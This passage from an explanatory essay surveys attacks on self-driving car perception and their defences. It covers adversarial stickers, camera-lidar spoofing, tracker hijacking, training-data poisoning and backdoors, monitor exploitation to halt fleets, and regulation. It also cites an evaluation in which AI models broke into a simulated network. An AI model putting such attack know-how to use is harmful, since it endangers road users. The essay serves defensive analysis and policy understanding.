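After an alarm, a car with a driver can ask the driver for help. A robotaxi has to respond by itself, usually by stopping. A fairly gentle stop from 30 m/s, at 3 m/s², takes ten seconds and 150 metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to know whether the side of the road is free, and its perception may be what failed. The car could follow a path it planned before the alarm, but a plan that covers only several seconds might run out before the car stops.

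A stopped car is a hazard to the traffic behind it. By the same stopping-distance formula, a driver at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 101 metres to stop, and more if the road is wet. A driver coming round a bend may not see the stopped car from that far away. The fallback should therefore depend on the road, since stopping can be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway.

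Stopping a car also takes an attacker less skill than steering it. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. An attacker can exploit a monitor by making a scene look strange enough to raise an alarm, without knowing what the model will output, and a more sensitive monitor makes this easier.

As with doubtful V2X alarms, it helps to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A Simplex design also needs a rule for returning control to the learned model. If control returns as soon as the alarm ends, an attacker can make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. If it returns only after a remote operator has checked the car, a single attack can leave many cars waiting. If 30 cars stop at the same time, three operators who need four minutes per car would take 40 minutes to clear them. The company could route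 its other taxis around the place where the first few stopped, but the attacker would then have closed that road to the whole fleet.

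## Why do few research defences reach production vehicles?

A perception model that resists manipulation would be better than monitors if an attacker can close a road just by setting them off. Researchers have worked on such models for about a decade. Carmakers publish too little for anyone to say how many of the resulting defences they use, but outsiders have found few signs of them. Each defence reduces accuracy, takes time or costs money on every journey, but helps only during an attack.

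### Training on manipulated images

Adversarial training teaches a model with images that somebody has already manipulated. Yan and Yin write its goal as

minimise over θ (average of (maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y))), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model f, and ε limits the size of the change δ. For each training image x, the training procedure searches for the change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts θ so that the model still gives the correct answer y. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one, but training takes about eight times as long if the search takes seven steps per image.

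Madry, Makelov and colleagues measured the effect in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They used small photographs of ten kinds of object and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on manipulated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

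The attacker had full access to the trained model, so 45.8% is already the result against someone who knows the defence.

The loss on ordinary photographs is the bigger obstacle for a carmaker. If a share q of all images is manipulated and every error is equally bad, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when

q × 42.3 > (1 − q) × 7.9

which means that about one image in six would have to be manipulated. If only one in a million is, an error caused by an attacker must be about 190,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the method. That isn't absurd, since a tracker corrects many ordinary errors within a frame or two. It is still a difficult argument to make to the people responsible for everyday crashes. Training against faint changes to a whole image also gives little assurance against a sticker, so a carmaker would have to train against stickers as well.

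### Guarantees against stickers

Some defences come with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of change that provably can't alter this answer:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has strength σ, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then

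R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which already exceeds the limit. The guarantee covers a very faint change spread over the whole image, but a sticker is far outside it.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against stickers that cause images to be misclassified. It classifies the image repeatedly, masking a different part each time, so that at least one mask hides the whole sticker wherever it is. If the answers differ, it adds a second mask to the images that gave the less common answers, to find out which answer doesn't depend on the sticker. On photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, it was correct 83.9% of the time without an attack. For 62.1% of the photographs, it was provably correct whatever the attacker put in a square covering 2% of the image. This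 proof holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, but it doesn't apply to a larger sticker or several stickers.

With 36 mask positions, the computer has to run the model at least 36 times per image. At 5 milliseconds per run, one after another, that takes 0.18 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres. The size of the mask is a worse problem. In a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square covering 2% of the area is about 204 pixels wide. The stop sign in the earlier example was only 75 pixels wide at 10 metres, so a mask large enough to hide the sticker could hide the sign too.

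### Comparing sensors and frames

A car can also check one sensor against another. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road and a commercial autopilot braked. A lidar would have measured flat asphalt there, so checking the camera against it could have revealed the false pedestrian.

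CAD, which compares the observations of different cars, caught 85.3% of anomalies on the test track but later missed most attacks that moved a car by half a metre. Comparing the sensors of a single car has a further weakness, because the same object can fool more than one of them. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of objects such as traffic cones until a camera and a lidar both missed them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against systems that the researchers knew. The earlier calculation for a camera and a radar assumed that the two sensors fail independently, which is not true under an attack like this.

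Lidar is also easier to attack on the road than it used to be. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2025 demonstration in which researchers deceived a vehicle's lidar from 110 metres away while the vehicle was driving at 60 km/h. Adding lidar raises the cost of every car, and conflicting sensor readings cause unnecessary braking even without an attack.

Checking consistency over time is easier to add, since most cars already track objects from frame to frame. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time when they altered three frames, while attacks that also took the tracker into account succeeded almost every time. These attacks shifted the object's detected position slightly, so that the tracker calculated a false speed and moved its own estimate of the object's position out of the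 car's path.

A stricter version compares an object's label with its movement. A "pedestrian" travelling at 50 km/h is probably a misclassified car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) reports a detector that caught 99% of attacks by people who knew about it, with a false positive rate of 5%. This is the best result against an informed attacker among the four defences. But at that rate, a car tracking 20 objects would wrongly flag one of them on average.

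### Is it cost, secrecy, a lack of attacks or a lack of awareness?

Part of the explanation is how a defence affects normal driving. The cars on the parking roof stored signs in memory, which makes hiding attacks much harder, and Waymo's validation layer can catch a bad path whatever its cause. Both are also useful when there is no attack. Adversarial training and masking make performance slightly worse in normal driving, so they need a separate justification. A defence seems more likely to reach customers if it also solves a problem that occurs without an attacker.

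Closed products explain low adoption less well than researchers sometimes suggest. They stop outsiders from showing that a defence works in a particular car, but a carmaker can test any published defence on its own model, and may have done so and been unimpressed. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers and called for more realistic security evaluations, more studies of whole systems and more work on effective defences. If the research is as immature as this suggests, low adoption may partly reflect sound judgement by carmakers.

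The lack of known attacks is a stronger explanation. The NIS Cooperation Group wrote in January 2026 that nobody had recorded an attack aimed directly at the AI on board a vehicle. It added that such an attack would be hard to prove, so some may have gone unrecorded. Attackers may also have better options. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) notes that a physical attack can succeed in tests and still put attackers off because it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to set up.

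Outside the car industry, attacks on learned models seem rare but not unknown. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. The largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security, so this is not an automotive sample. Twenty-four participants said someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five cases involved autonomous vehicles, where image recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

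Another of the five is more worrying for carmakers. Employees labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. The report doesn't identify the industry, but carmakers also buy labels from outside firms.

The survey also asked why people considered an attack irrelevant. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders had no access to the training data. For evasion, it was that attackers couldn't reach the data the model receives in use. These are good reasons for a hospital that runs its own clinical studies, but not for a carmaker that trains on customers' recordings and sells cars that respond to anything beside the road. A carmaker that copied its threat assessment from another industry would therefore underestimate both attacks.

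Organisations that had experienced or expected an attack had more protective measures. This fits the idea that companies wait for an incident before adding protection, although the survey can't show whether the measures came first.

Low awareness is another plausible reason, but there is little evidence for it. In the same survey, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Those who knew more about such attacks were more concerned about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, none chosen for a connection with cars, and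 ten had worked with machine learning, leaving only two for comparison.

In 2021, Dede and colleagues called the car industry's lack of expertise in AI security "a major barrier". That was the judgement of two European bodies rather than a measurement. Neither survey asked carmakers which defences they had tried and rejected, which would be the most direct way to choose between the explanations.

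### What the rules ask for

Carmakers might adopt defences without waiting for an incident if regulations required it. In Europe and other places that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Regulation 155 requires the maker to manage cybersecurity risks from development until long after the sale, and Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. Engineers usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary cybersecurity standard, to meet Regulation 155. The safety standard ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, and another, ISO/PAS 8800, covers errors in a vehicle's AI.

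| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it name poisoning or evasion? | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where applied | Neither, but it covers false sensor inputs | Audit of the maker, assessment of the vehicle |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where applied | Neither | Audit of the update process, at least every three years |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Neither, though a risk analysis can include both | Documented threat and risk analysis |
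| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | No, it excludes cyberattacks | Analysis and tests of scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Its subject is AI errors, not attackers | Safety argument, records of datasets |
| EU AI Act | Due to reach cars through later vehicle rules | Both | Not yet settled for cars |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting possible objections | Leaves cybersecurity mainly to 155 and 156 | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring on the road |

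Most of this evidence concerns how a company works. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, explains that Regulations 155 and 156 need a very different approach from conventional rules because they rely on audits. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate criteria for auditing the maker and for testing the vehicle. According to *UN R155 compliance*, from the security company VicOne, makers commonly present the risk analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence in the audit. A carmaker could therefore list manipulated signs as a threat, describe how it monitors for it and pass the audit without using any of the defences above.

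A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but nobody has a good one. If the authorities published 100 manipulated signs, carmakers would train their models on those 100, and an attacker would use a different one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has said that vehicle tests need to account for the specifics of AI, but this doesn't settle which attacks the tests should include.

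The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring specific protection. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't apply to cars directly, but vehicle rules have to take its requirements into account. In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group gave August 2027 as the scheduled date for this.

The main change for self-driving cars in 2026 is the UN's new framework. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185, the binding version for countries with type approval, is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

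GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of documents from the negotiations, explains that the framework relies less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring on the road and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). This approach could help security because an assessor can ask where the training data came from. But the guidance on what counts as good evidence was still a draft in mid-2026. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by another security company, describes the framework's cybersecurity requirements as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. In 2026, the negotiators worked on amending those two regulations, mostly for vehicles that several companies build in stages.

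In the United States, by contrast, makers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, supports the global framework but objects to making its safety cases and process rules binding in the US. American law requires standards to be objective and measurable, and the Alliance argues that a requirement to drive as well as "a competent and careful human driver" is neither. This objection is reasonable, and it would apply even more strongly to a requirement such as "resists manipulated signs". The Alliance mentions a federal cybersecurity standard only as a proposal. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems, and these reports could reveal an attack afterwards if somebody recognised it as one.

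China's cybersecurity standard GB 44495 has been mandatory for new vehicle types since January 2026. It groups its technical requirements under external connections, communications, software updates and data, with no separate heading for model training. China's representative told the UN negotiators in January that the national regulation on automated driving builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

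None of these rules gives an authority a way to inspect a trained model for a backdoor. The NIS Cooperation Group rated tampering by a hostile state during training among the 14 most serious of 107 risks. It wrote that this risk would be "highly complex to assess" and recommended restricting high-risk suppliers instead. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department also restricted suppliers, with a rule against driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Excluding a supplier removes the need to inspect its model, but doesn't protect against a dishonest labelling firm or a staged scene within the country.

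### Rating an attack that nobody has recorded

Without a record of attacks, engineers have to estimate how likely each one is. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) scores threats on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the number of people affected and how easy the weakness is to discover. Poisoning the decision model gets 3.8, the average of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. Faking a sensor's identity gets 3, and the difference comes entirely from the number of people affected and ease of discovery. These scores are the assessors' judgments, which are useful for setting priorities but don't measure how often attacks happen.

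ISO/SAE 21434 offers a method for assessing the attacker more closely, which assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. An attack's feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low from 25.

Recent AI systems put the points for time and expertise in doubt. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The median cost for the newer model was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never broken in.

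The table applies the standard's points to two attacks, one on a carmaker's training servers and one using a misleading poster. The choice of points and the assumption about how much AI helps are both illustrative.

| | Servers, human expert | Servers, with AI | Poster, human expert | Poster, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
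| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 18 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Medium | Medium |

Cutting the time from six months to a week makes the server attack likely enough that a carmaker has to plan for it. The poster attack's rating barely changes, because an attacker still has to rent a car, test the poster and put it up where it will work.

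The institute's results weaken ratings based on a shortage of skilled intruders. They matter most when an intruder has access to the manufacturer's servers. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers are expected to keep their risk assessments up to date, so a rating from 2023 needs to be reviewed.

But the experiment had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. It also involved no vehicle, so the models didn't send a message on a CAN bus, cross the gateway that separates a car's entertainment system from its brakes, or fool a camera. Nor did they poison a training set in a way that survived the maker's tests, which an intruder who reaches the training servers would still have to do. Carmakers can also use the same AI models to find their own weaknesses first, although patching a car takes longer than patching an office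 network.

### Repairing a fleet

A carmaker might reasonably skip an expensive defence if it could repair its cars quickly after the first attack. Suppose a printed poster makes a sign reader detect a speed limit of 5 km/h. The first incidents will look like ordinary mistakes, and engineers need recordings of the poster to find out that the incidents have a common cause. The engineers can then stop the car from adjusting its speed to signs, which removes a feature but doesn't require a new model.

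For a lasting repair, the engineers collect and label images of the poster, add variations of it so that the attacker can't simply print another, and retrain the model. They also have to repeat their earlier tests, because retraining can break something that worked before and the repaired model has almost no record on the road. Under Regulation 156, the maker must work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority has to approve the change before release. The NIS Cooperation Group adds that the car must be able to verify the update and return to a safe state if it fails.

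A cautious maker then sends the update to a small part of its fleet before the rest. Ten thousand cars driving 30 miles a day cover 2.1 million miles in a week, so a new fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles should appear about 21 times. Meanwhile, the other cars still run the old model, so the attacker can keep using the poster on them.

A 2025 recall gives an idea of how long it takes to fix vehicles already on the road. On 22 September, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. Nothing suggests an attack. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November, 56 days after the incident. The formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, followed in December. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, and it recorded more after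 the update. Waymo owns its taxis and can update them whenever it wants, but its first repair didn't fully solve the problem.

Private cars can take longer to update because some are rarely connected and some owners postpone updates. In 2015, after two researchers showed they could control a car's steering and brakes remotely, its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Those researchers had documented exactly how their attack worked, and the school bus reports had an obvious common element. After a real attack on a learned model, however, engineers might have only a few crashes and no idea what the trigger was. Until they found it, they wouldn't know what to retrain the model on.
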